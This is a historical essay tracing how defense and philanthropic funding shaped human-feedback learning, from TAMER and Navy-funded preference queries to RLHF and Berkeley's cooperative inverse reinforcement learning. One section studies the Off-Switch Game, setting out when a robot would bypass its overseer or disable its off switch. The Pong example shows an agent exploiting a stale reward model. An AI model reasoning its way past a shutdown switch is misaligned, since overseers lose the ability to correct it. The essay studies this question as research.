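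The agent saw the two latest screens as 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn to interpret from a few hundred key presses. So before involving a human trainer, the researchers ran the game with random actions and trained a network to compress each pair of screens into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct them. The trainer then had to teach only a small network that used those 100 numbers to predict the trainer's signal for each of the game's four actions.

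Deep TAMER uses a much wider delay window than the one for Mountain Car. It assumes that a signal refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every delay equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each signal applies to about 76 steps, each of which gets about 1.3% of the credit. Most of those steps had little to do with what the trainer meant, so the method relies on having many signals. Across them, actions that deserve praise will appear in the window more often than they would by chance.

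The program also uses each signal many times. It stores every signal in a replay buffer, with the steps in its window. It trains on a new signal at once, so that the trainer sees an effect. Every 10 steps, it trains again on a random selection from the buffer. Without the buffer, the agent would have learned only when the trainer pressed a key, which was typically about once every 25 steps, or around 1,000 times in a session.

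Nine people took part. Each played two games of Bowling, practiced training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. All nine agents ended up playing at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. On average, the agents passed the trainers' scores after 7 minutes and those of a professional game tester after 15. Another five people used the original TAMER on the same images and made no progress. Well-known automatic methods also failed at this game, scoring between 35 and 70 out of 270 even after days of training.

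The result shows that an agent can outdo the people who trained it, but two games are a weak measure of how well a person can bowl. Bowling also suited the method. A player makes a few decisions and then waits for the ball to reach the pins, so an automatic learner rarely gets a score, while a person can see at once that the bowler is standing in the wrong place. It's less clear how Deep TAMER would do in a game where good and bad actions often fall within the same four seconds.

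### From demonstration to intervention to evaluation

Approval and disapproval are a slow way to teach a drone to fly, because a drone that starts with random movements may crash before it does anything worth praising. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, therefore proposed combining several ways of teaching in a fixed order, modeled on how people teach each other, with the person doing less at each stage. First the person demonstrates the task. Then the machine tries it, and the person takes over when something is about to go wrong. Once the machine is fairly competent, the person only evaluates it. Finally, the machine practices alone, using a reward function learned from everything the person did earlier.

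The order makes sense, but the proposal doesn't settle when to move from one stage to the next. Waytowich and colleagues suggest switching when the machine reaches a set level of performance, when the person can't provide more of one kind of teaching, or when the machine's actions score higher than the person's on the learned reward function.

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues tested the first two stages in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2019). Four people taught a simulated drone to land on a small pad on top of a vehicle, and a landing within half a meter of the center counted as a success. Each person taught the drone in three ways: by demonstration only, by intervention only, and by demonstration for the first half of the flights and intervention for the second. To intervene, the person held down a trigger on the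 controller and flew the drone, and the program added those moments to its data and retrained immediately. The drone responds to the person's corrections, which avoids the awkward part of DAgger.

After 20 training flights, drones taught by both demonstration and intervention landed successfully 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstration alone. After 8 flights the figures were 74.75% and 54%, and after 4 there was little difference. Intervention alone did worst overall because the drone began with random behavior and the person had to correct nearly everything. The combined method also needed less data than demonstration alone. At 20 flights it used about 1,575 recorded moments of human control, 38% fewer, and the average reduction across all flight counts was 32%.

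As with Pomerleau's van, the likely explanation is that interventions show the machine how to recover from mistakes, which good demonstrations don't. With only four participants, the 14-point gap at 20 flights is a little over twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. Interventions also reduced the data needed but not the person's time, because someone still had to watch every flight.

For comparison, the researchers trained a drone by standard reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for landing. When it had to control all four joystick commands, as the people did, it still failed after 1,000 flights. When the researchers fixed its rate of descent, leaving it only two commands to learn, it landed every time after about 500 flights. Most of the difficulty was in learning to descend smoothly, which a person can easily demonstrate but a drone is unlikely to discover by chance.

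A follow-up, *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019), combined demonstrations directly with reinforcement learning on the same drone-landing task and on a simulated moon lander. The moon lander's reward came from the game rather than from a person. The earlier drone-landing experiment had also left human evaluation for later, so neither study tested the stage that came from TAMER.

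### What the military setting favored

A soldier who has to retrain a drone in the field has little time, no programming skills, and probably no simulator of the place where it will fly. The soldier would therefore want a method that learns from little data, accepts a non-expert as a teacher, works without a simulator, and responds in real time. TAMER and its successors aim to do all of this, but that does not by itself show that these aims came from the military setting.

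The researchers give other reasons. Knox and Stone want to avoid wear on robots, financial losses while an agent learns, and autonomous cars that learn by hitting barriers. They also say that most people who know how to do a task can't program an agent to do it. Warnell and colleagues want fast training on an ordinary laptop, for robots that have no simulator. Waytowich and colleagues come closest to Oblinger's plan when they write of "fielding" systems that people can train on the fly without expert programming, but they don't mention soldiers either. A maker of household robots could give all of these reasons. MacGlashan and colleagues begin with much the same ones.

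The basic idea did not start with DARPA's program either. Knox and Stone cite earlier researchers who had trained robot dogs by a method borrowed from animal trainers, and others who had let people reward an agent in a virtual kitchen. Knox and Stone added a model of the trainer's judgment that could handle complex tasks. In both papers they thank DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which gave Knox a graduate fellowship. DARPA's contract with SRI required every paper from the sponsored work to state who had paid for it. If the Texas group worked under similar terms, it had to acknowledge DARPA even if the program had little influence on the idea. The group's *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*, by Fasel, Quinlan and Stone (2009), looks more like work done specifically for the program. Its title includes the program's name, and it starts from the complaint that reinforcement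 learning needs an expert to define each task.

The Army's influence is easier to see. Its employees wrote most of *Deep TAMER*, which explains how its method differs from one that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a few months earlier, in which people compared pairs of clips. That earlier method, the forerunner of RLHF for chatbots, needed a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps of practice, which an AI company can easily provide but an Army unit with a robot can't. The Army laboratory probably pushed the research toward fast, real-time teaching, though it didn't invent the idea.

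The experiments were less military than the aims. Trainers taught agents to bowl and to land a simulated drone, in quiet conditions and with nobody trying to mislead the agents. Deep TAMER needed no simulator during teaching, but it needed one beforehand to collect the screens for its first network. The drone was supposed to learn in the field, but it flew only in simulation. Goecks and colleagues planned to move to real drones and expected that fitting the software onto a small aircraft's computer would be a serious obstacle.

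### The method in 2025 and 2026

Histories of RLHF now place TAMER near the beginning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names it as one of the first papers with an approach similar to the modern one, because it learned a model of human judgment and then trained the agent's behavior on that model. Chatbot companies, however, mostly collect comparisons rather than real-time approval. Deep TAMER came too late to have led to the comparison method, which Warnell and colleagues already cite. If this line of defense-funded work influenced RLHF, it did so through the papers of 2008 and 2009.

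Researchers still disagree about what approval means. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), a review of reward design, classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward with a prediction of the person's, and COACH as one that guides the policy directly. According to the review, the main theoretical lesson of this work is that human feedback is not the kind of reward that reinforcement learning normally assumes.

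Newer methods try to keep the speed of real-time feedback while relying less on the exact ratings. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, an earlier system where people rated an agent continuously as it acted. GUIDE did well on difficult visual tasks, but agents did much better when their trainers were stronger in certain cognitive skills, a serious drawback if anyone is supposed to be able to teach. Pref-GUIDE turns the ratings into comparisons between moments that are close together in time. If a trainer gives one moment a 3 and another a 7 a few seconds later, the program records only that the second was better. A trainer's standards may drift over an hour but are unlikely to change much in a few seconds, so these comparisons partly address the objection that led to COACH.

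In robotics, approval now often has a supporting role. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of ways to teach robot hands, describes promising results from combining approval with corrections, for example when an expert uses approval to filter out bad moments that would otherwise spoil the training data. The Cycle-of-Learning proposed something similar. The Army laboratory went on to a Minecraft competition and to battle planning. Researchers also still use TAMER to study the people who do the teaching. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether a robot's appearance makes people too generous with their praise, which would matter for any machine that learns from approval.

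## Asking a person to compare two behaviors: Navy-funded work and RLHF

Companies train chatbots on people's comparisons using a method that goes back to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers took their way of questioning people largely from three computer scientists at Oregon State University, whose work the Office of Naval Research had funded. Most of the rest of the method came from other sources, including a French group that had worked on the same problem at the same time.

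### Two short runs from the same starting point

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a way to train agents on tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a complex robot. The agent shows an expert two short runs that begin in the same situation, and the expert picks the one closer to the behavior they have in mind. The researchers call this a trajectory preference query, where a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in a run. In most of their tests, a run lasted 10 or 20 steps, much shorter than a full attempt at the task.

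The agent assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to what that policy would have done. To measure how far apart two runs are, the program goes through them step by step and adds up the differences in situation and in action. If d(A) is the average distance between run A and the runs the target policy would produce from the same start, then

P(expert prefers A to B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ),

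where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how error-prone the expert is. Wilson and colleagues set σ to 1. If A is at distance 3 and B at distance 5, the expert picks A about 98% of the time. If B is at 3.1, the figure is 54%, hardly better than a coin toss.

The agent doesn't know the target policy and never sees a score for its behavior, so it infers the policy from the expert's answers. Suppose only two policies are possible and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. The expert would pick A 98% of the time if the first policy is the target and 50% of the time if the second is. When the expert picks A, the probability of the first policy rises from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or about 66%. In practice there are infinitely many possible policies, so the agent draws a large sample of plausible ones and adopts the most probable policy in it.

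### Choosing what to ask

Because each answer gives the agent little information, Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing informative questions. In query by disagreement, the agent draws two policies that remain plausible and runs both from the same starting point. It asks the expert to compare the runs only if they differ enough that an expert with one of the policies in mind would pick that policy's run about 95% of the time. Otherwise, it tries another starting point.

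The other way, expected belief change, takes about ten times as much computation. The agent generates many candidate pairs and calculates how much each possible answer would change its beliefs about the target policy. It weights these changes by how likely each answer is and asks about the pair with the largest expected change.

On Mountain Car, the problem of rocking a car out of a valley, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Random pairs often looked almost the same, because many different policies move the car in nearly the same way. Choosing the queries this way also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart, but it made little difference in the other two tests. A simulated gymnast learned a handstand from only 25 random queries, which left little to improve, and random queries also worked quite well for balancing a bicycle.

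The expert that answered these queries was a program with a hand-designed policy, not a person. It made its mistakes according to the same formula that the agent assumed, so the method was tested under about the best conditions it could have. A real person might instead judge a run by how much progress it makes, even if it looks nothing like the ideal run. The method also needs a simulator that can start the agent in any chosen situation, which is easy for a simulated car but much harder for a real one.

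### What the Navy was paying for

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge only one funder, the Office of Naval Research, under grant N00014-11-1-0106. Oregon State University's *Project Description* lists the paper under a project on learning from an on-the-spot expert and names the Navy as the project's only funder. In *Research Projects*, Tadepalli calls his Navy project with Fern "Active Transfer Learning" and includes trajectory queries in it. The grant very probably belonged to a Navy program of the same name. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012), by Judah, Fern and Dietterich, acknowledges a grant from that program whose number is one lower.

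Lermusiaux, Lu and colleagues, whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was also part of the program, describe its aims in *Active Transfer Learning (ATL) for Ocean Modeling*. The Navy wanted basic research toward machines that work reliably in changing, unconstrained environments. These machines should use all their existing knowledge, as well as an expert who is only occasionally available, and should be able to decide for themselves when to ask the expert something.

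An agent that chooses its questions to avoid wasting an expert's time fits the program well. The program's researchers were also meeting by January 2011, before the paper came out. So the Navy plausibly influenced the choice of problem.

It is less likely that the Navy asked for comparisons. The program's main criticism of existing methods was that they used experts only to label examples, when an expert should be able to pass on rich knowledge as they would to a human student. Choosing between two runs, if anything, conveys less than labeling does. The 2012 paper also doesn't cover transferring knowledge between tasks, which was half of the program. In the same project, Oregon State University was exploring other kinds of interaction, such as having the expert criticize the agent's practice runs or say what to do in a particular situation. It looks as though the Navy wanted better ways to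 use an expert, and comparisons were one of several that the researchers came up with.

### The 2017 method

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) were interested in tasks for which nobody knows how to write a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. They link this difficulty to worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. They wanted a method that required no expertise from the user, took little of the user's time, and worked on much harder tasks than earlier methods had.

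Their system runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. The program trains the reward network to fit all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then uses the updated network.

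The reward network gives every step a number. If R₁ is the sum of these numbers over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the sums are 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

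People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The adjustment matters more when the gap between the sums is large. With sums of 10 and 0, a person would choose the second clip about once in 22,000 times under the original formula, so a single slip would count as very strong evidence that the network was wrong. With the adjustment, the chance is about 5%.

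The program trains the network with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's answer. In the example with sums of 2 and 1, the penalty is about 0.3 if the person picks the first clip and 1.2 if the person picks the second. In the second case, training lowers the predicted rewards for the first clip and raises those for the second.

The researchers also tried to choose informative questions by training three reward networks on different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. This resembles query by disagreement, but in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The 2012 paper's tenfold saving on Mountain Car therefore didn't carry over reliably, at least with this cruder way of choosing pairs.

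### Tests with real people

Contractors made most of the comparisons. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then spent 3 to 5 seconds on each pair of behaviors, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. The agents practiced so much that this feedback covered less than 1% of what they did.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents given the real reward function. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained by people beat a standard agent trained on the game's own score. The standard agent rarely passed another car by chance, while people rewarded any progress toward doing so. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues ran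 each task only once with human feedback, so luck could account for some of these differences.

The researchers also taught agents behaviors for which they had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that a contractor could have taught the backflip.

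The most important experiment for human oversight may be one in which the feedback stopped early. The researchers trained the reward network only on comparisons from the beginning of training, using simulated answers, and then let the agent continue to practice. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies never ended. As its behavior changed, the agent reached situations that the network hadn't learned to judge, and it followed the network's mistaken predictions. Pomerleau's van had a similar problem when it drifted into situations its driver hadn't shown it. The remedy is also similar to DAgger's, in that people have to keep judging the agent's behavior as it changes.

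The researchers estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already close, the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of questions much further. The Navy's program assumed the expert would be available only occasionally, whereas a company can hire as many contractors as it needs and so can afford to ask thousands of rather uninformative questions.

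### What the companies took and what they added

Christiano and colleagues write that their way of getting feedback "closely follows" the Oregon State paper. They credit the basic approach, learning a reward from comparisons and training the agent on it, to papers from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and others in France. They describe the algorithms of TAMER and related methods as less similar to their own, but note that TAMER also learned a reward function.

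The French group had published on learning from comparisons in 2011. In *Interactive Robot Education*, a 2013 workshop paper, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested the group's methods with a real robot and a real person, training a small wheeled robot to drive up to another robot. After each run, the person touched its front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, and its back sensors if it was worse. In all five trials, the robot could reach its target after five answers. In one trial, a wrong answer led the robot astray, but it recovered after the next answer. The task was very simple, with 16 situations and five actions, and the researchers themselves were the teachers.

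The source of funding for the French work is less clear. Akrour and his two co-authors worked in a joint group of two French public research organizations, CNRS and INRIA, and the Université Paris-Sud. Swarm robotics, for which they cite the European project Symbrion, inspired the robot task. Civilian public money is therefore the most likely source, but neither fact establishes who funded the 2012 and 2014 papers.

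The two groups also learned from each other. Wilson and colleagues present short runs as an improvement on the French paper of 2011, whose method needed runs long enough to show how often the agent gets into each kind of situation. Akrour and colleagues then planned to extend their method to short stretches of behavior, citing the Oregon State paper as inspiration. They expected an expert's preferences to be more informative about a well-chosen excerpt than about a whole run.

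The short query was thus the Oregon State group's main contribution, and it proved practical. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group, but used less than ten times as much human time. Their one change to the query was that the two clips usually start from different situations, because they couldn't reset an Atari game to any situation they liked. This makes an answer harder to interpret, since a person might prefer a clip because the agent acted well in it or because it started in a better position.

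| Step | What it added | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2008–2009 | A learned model of a trainer's approval | DARPA and the National Science Foundation |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Comparisons of short runs, tested with a simulated expert | Office of Naval Research |
| Akrour's group, 2011–2014 | A reward learned from comparisons, with the agent then trained on it | Unclear, probably civilian public funders |
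| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Neural networks, non-expert judges and much harder tasks | OpenAI and DeepMind |

The companies added substantially to the earlier work. The French group's tasks had at most four directions of movement or a small number of situations, and researchers had to choose the features that the reward depended on. The 2017 agents controlled bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom or played games from the screen, and the network learned what people were responding to. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that the 2012 method could handle complex tasks or real human feedback. They thanked only OpenAI and DeepMind for support, and their long-term aim, for powerful systems to serve "complex human values", had little to do with the Navy's reasons for funding the earlier paper.

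RLHF would probably exist without the Navy's grant. The French group had the basic approach and had begun its work before the Oregon State paper appeared. Short clips might have come later, but the 2017 team experimented with clip length and could well have discovered their advantages on its own. It found that single frames required many more comparisons than clips did. The Navy's money most likely had more influence on how, and perhaps how soon, people were first asked for comparisons than on whether anyone would train agents on them.

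### Preference training today

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from the 2017 paper and the French work to language models, which researchers began training this way between 2019 and 2022. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas the earlier judges compared two clips. Developers can then fit a reward model to the comparisons, as in the 2017 paper, and train the language model on it, or they can use the comparisons to adjust the language model directly.

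The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization. It uses the same kind of formula, but replaces the predicted reward with a measure of how much the model has changed. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either of two answers, and the new one is twice as likely to give the answer people preferred as the other. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, this gives a predicted probability of 2/3 that people prefer that answer, and training raises that probability. Developers avoid the errors of a separate reward model, but the resulting models tend to give less varied answers.

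Khorasani and colleagues class the Oregon State paper with the direct methods because it also went from comparisons to a policy without a separate reward model. In this respect it resembles some current training more than the 2017 paper does, though that doesn't show that the later researchers took the idea from it. When Khorasani and colleagues compared their own method with RLHF, they used simulated judges that answered according to a formula, a weakness their tests share with the 2012 paper. In the main test, a majority vote of 500 judges decided each comparison.

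The Navy still pays for research on agents that learn from people. The Office of Naval Research's *Machine Learning, Reasoning and Intelligence*, a program page tied to its fiscal 2025 call, invites work on learning from examples, instructions and demonstrations. It doesn't mention asking people which of two behaviors they prefer, or suggest that the Navy is looking for new ways to do so. A project on such comparisons could fit under so broad a heading, but the stated goal is agents that need "minimal human supervision".

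## Learning what a person wants: mixed funding at Berkeley

In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to study alignment, or how to keep the goals of AI systems in line with people's. Open Philanthropy (2016), a charitable funder, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the center. The funder considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic that it knew of. Defense agencies also helped pay for some of the center's best-known papers. Most of these papers are about how a machine can work out what a person wants when the person can't state it exactly.

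### Inferring a goal from behavior

Suppose a program uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a driver's reward function from the roads she chooses. If she regularly takes a road that is five minutes slower but avoids a $2 toll, the program could infer that five minutes are worth less than $2 to her. If a faster toll-free road opens, the program can predict that she would prefer it, while a program that only copied her turns would keep to the old road. The inference is uncertain because many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a driver who liked the scenery on the slower road would make the same choice. Programs therefore need further assumptions, and a common one is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

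Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with using this method to give a robot its goals. If a person's behavior in the morning shows that she wants coffee, a robot that adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Having the robot maximize her reward instead easily fixes this. The method also assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there, which is harder to fix. A person making coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat too long. She would teach it better by working less efficiently and explaining more.

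### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The reward function contains an unknown quantity, θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step both see the situation and choose an action, and then both receive the same reward,

R(situation, person's action, robot's action; θ).

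Each player also sees what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both of them. Nobody therefore has to add a bonus for teaching or asking questions.

Games in which two partners have private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each partner's best action can depend on everything the other has seen so far. In this game only θ is private, so the game can be treated as a planning problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". Researchers already have algorithms for this kind of planning under uncertainty.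 If the world can be in 100 situations and the person can have two goals, the coordinator has to consider 200 combinations. The robot can therefore act optimally without remembering the whole history, using only the current situation and the probability it assigns to each possible θ.

The simplified problem can still be very large, because the planner has to consider every possible rule for the person. With three actions and six possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the need to search through them in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program has access to the robot's planned response to each of the person's actions, so it can calculate the person's best action for each goal directly. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this cut the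 time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in a third of a second.

A more basic limitation is that the solution assumes the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a policy.

### When an expert is a poor teacher

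Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, which means the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who considered only her own turn would make two staples. A robot that assumes she is choosing this way can infer only that θ is below 0.5. If every value was equally likely at the start, its average estimate of θ is now 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. Because θ is really 0.49, they are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally.

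| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), but an expert would do it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

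This proves that expert performance isn't always the best lesson, but teaching has only a small advantage here. Most values of θ lie outside that range, and if all values are equally likely, teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3. Good driving was also an incomplete lesson for Pomerleau's van, but it left out how to recover from mistakes rather than what the person wanted.

The same paper tested the idea on a simulated robot on a grid, where the reward depended on how close the robot was to certain points. A simulated person steered for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and drove itself. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching program picked routes that earned a good reward and also resembled, on average, what the robot should do later. In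 one case it visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 points on the map, robots that learned from the teaching program did better than those that learned from the expert on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true reward function.

The robot also learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly good rather than perfect. A perfect demonstrator would take the same route under many different reward functions, so a robot that assumed perfection couldn't use the route to tell those functions apart.

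### Do people teach this way?

The teacher in that experiment was a program with an exact model of how the robot would interpret its actions, which real people don't have. Malik and colleagues studied this in their cooking game, where a person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and can't tell the robot which. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In the best solution, a person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would be pointless for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, since she would otherwise have prepared tomatoes.

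In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish over 90% of the time when the person chose actions as signals, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time, and about 40% if she also made mistakes.

Malik and colleagues then had 12 people cook with two virtual robots, one of which was programmed to assume that the person would teach it. That robot did clearly better only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes, and its advantage across all versions could have been due to chance. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. However, the experimenter had told all the participants which robot was which, and ten of them had a technical background. Many reported behaving the same way with both robots, and one picked ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. If most people teach in this way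 with either robot, a robot that assumes they are experts who aren't teaching will misinterpret their actions.

### Leaving the off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, who proposed the game, also used it to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to allow the plan or press the switch.

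Suppose the robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth half of 10, or 5, so the robot does best by leaving the switch working. If she makes the right decision only with probability q, waiting is worth

½ × 10q − ½ × 6(1 − q) = 8q − 3,

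which is more than 2 only if q is above 62.5%. With a less reliable person, the robot would do better to bypass her. If the robot is certain that its action is good, any chance of a mistake on her part is enough to make waiting worse. Sometimes this is the right result. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers can't simply make a robot extremely unsure of what people want, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. The argument also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot had other sources, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. The paper's reason for a machine to accept oversight therefore depends on the machine being suitably uncertain and the person being reliable enough.

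### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and it may give bad results elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behavior in the training environment:

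P(written function | true function) ∝ e^(βV).

Here V is the true value of the behavior that the written function produces in training, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing such functions.

In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has only grass, dirt and targets, and she forgets about lava. Any score for lava would have produced the same behavior on that map, so the robot can't tell from her reward function whether lava is good or bad. If it considers scores of −5, 0 and 5 equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that used the average might take a shortcut across the lava. The researchers' robot plans for the worst of the possible scores, so it goes around.

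Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava and counted how often the robot entered it. Their robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward function literally. It also did better when lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another, and when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. Every method did worse when a program first classified each square as grass, dirt or target, because the program sometimes mistook lava for a target. The researchers chose the faulty reward functions themselves, so the tests don't show how well the method would handle real designers' mistakes. The robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and the researchers suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases.

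### Cooking with a partner

An agent that trains by playing against copies of itself can beat people at Go without having played against a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this works because Go is competitive. In their competitive example, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points with its partner's help but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

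The researchers tested cooperation in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and got 12 to 17 usable games for each. They trained a model to copy these players by behavioral cloning, then trained an agent with that model as its partner. Sixty online workers each played with either this agent or one of two other kinds of agent, which had trained only with agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two.

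Agents trained with copies of themselves were often inflexible. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots. Carroll and colleagues cite Pomerleau's work on ALVINN for behavioral cloning, so their study draws on defense-funded research even though its acknowledgments include no defense agency.

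The human models worked only in the kitchens where people had played. In *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), Yang, Carroll and Dragan tried to model players in new kitchens, using simulated players in place of people. A model trained from scratch on a small amount of data never delivered a soup. Training a network to play nearly perfectly and then adjusting it to behave like these players worked better. The researchers chose this method because they reasoned that people are closer to perfect play than to random play. Agents trained with the resulting models scored highest in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly.

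### Who paid

These are the funders and university centers in the five papers' acknowledgment lines.

| Paper | Defense agencies | Philanthropy | National Science Foundation | University centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | DARPA (SIMPLEX program and a Defense Sciences Office contract) | Future of Life Institute | Yes | Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Deep Drive |
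| Off-switch game, 2016 | None | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute | Yes | Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Deep Drive |
| Inverse reward design, 2017 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute | Yes | Human-Compatible AI |
| Overcooked study, 2019 | None | Open Philanthropy | Yes | None |
| Overcooked follow-up, 2022 | Office of Naval Research | None | Yes | None |

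Three of the five papers acknowledge defense money, each from a different agency, and a paper's subject doesn't predict whether it does. The 2019 Overcooked study is about human-machine teamwork, a priority for the Army Research Laboratory, but it has no defense funder, while its follow-up on much the same subject has one. The acknowledgments probably reflect the grants the researchers held at the time more than what any agency had asked for.

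The Air Force and Navy entries are also hard to connect to a particular request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give no program or grant number for the Air Force money. The Navy money came from its Young Investigator Program, which supports early-career academics in many fields.

### What SIMPLEX was for

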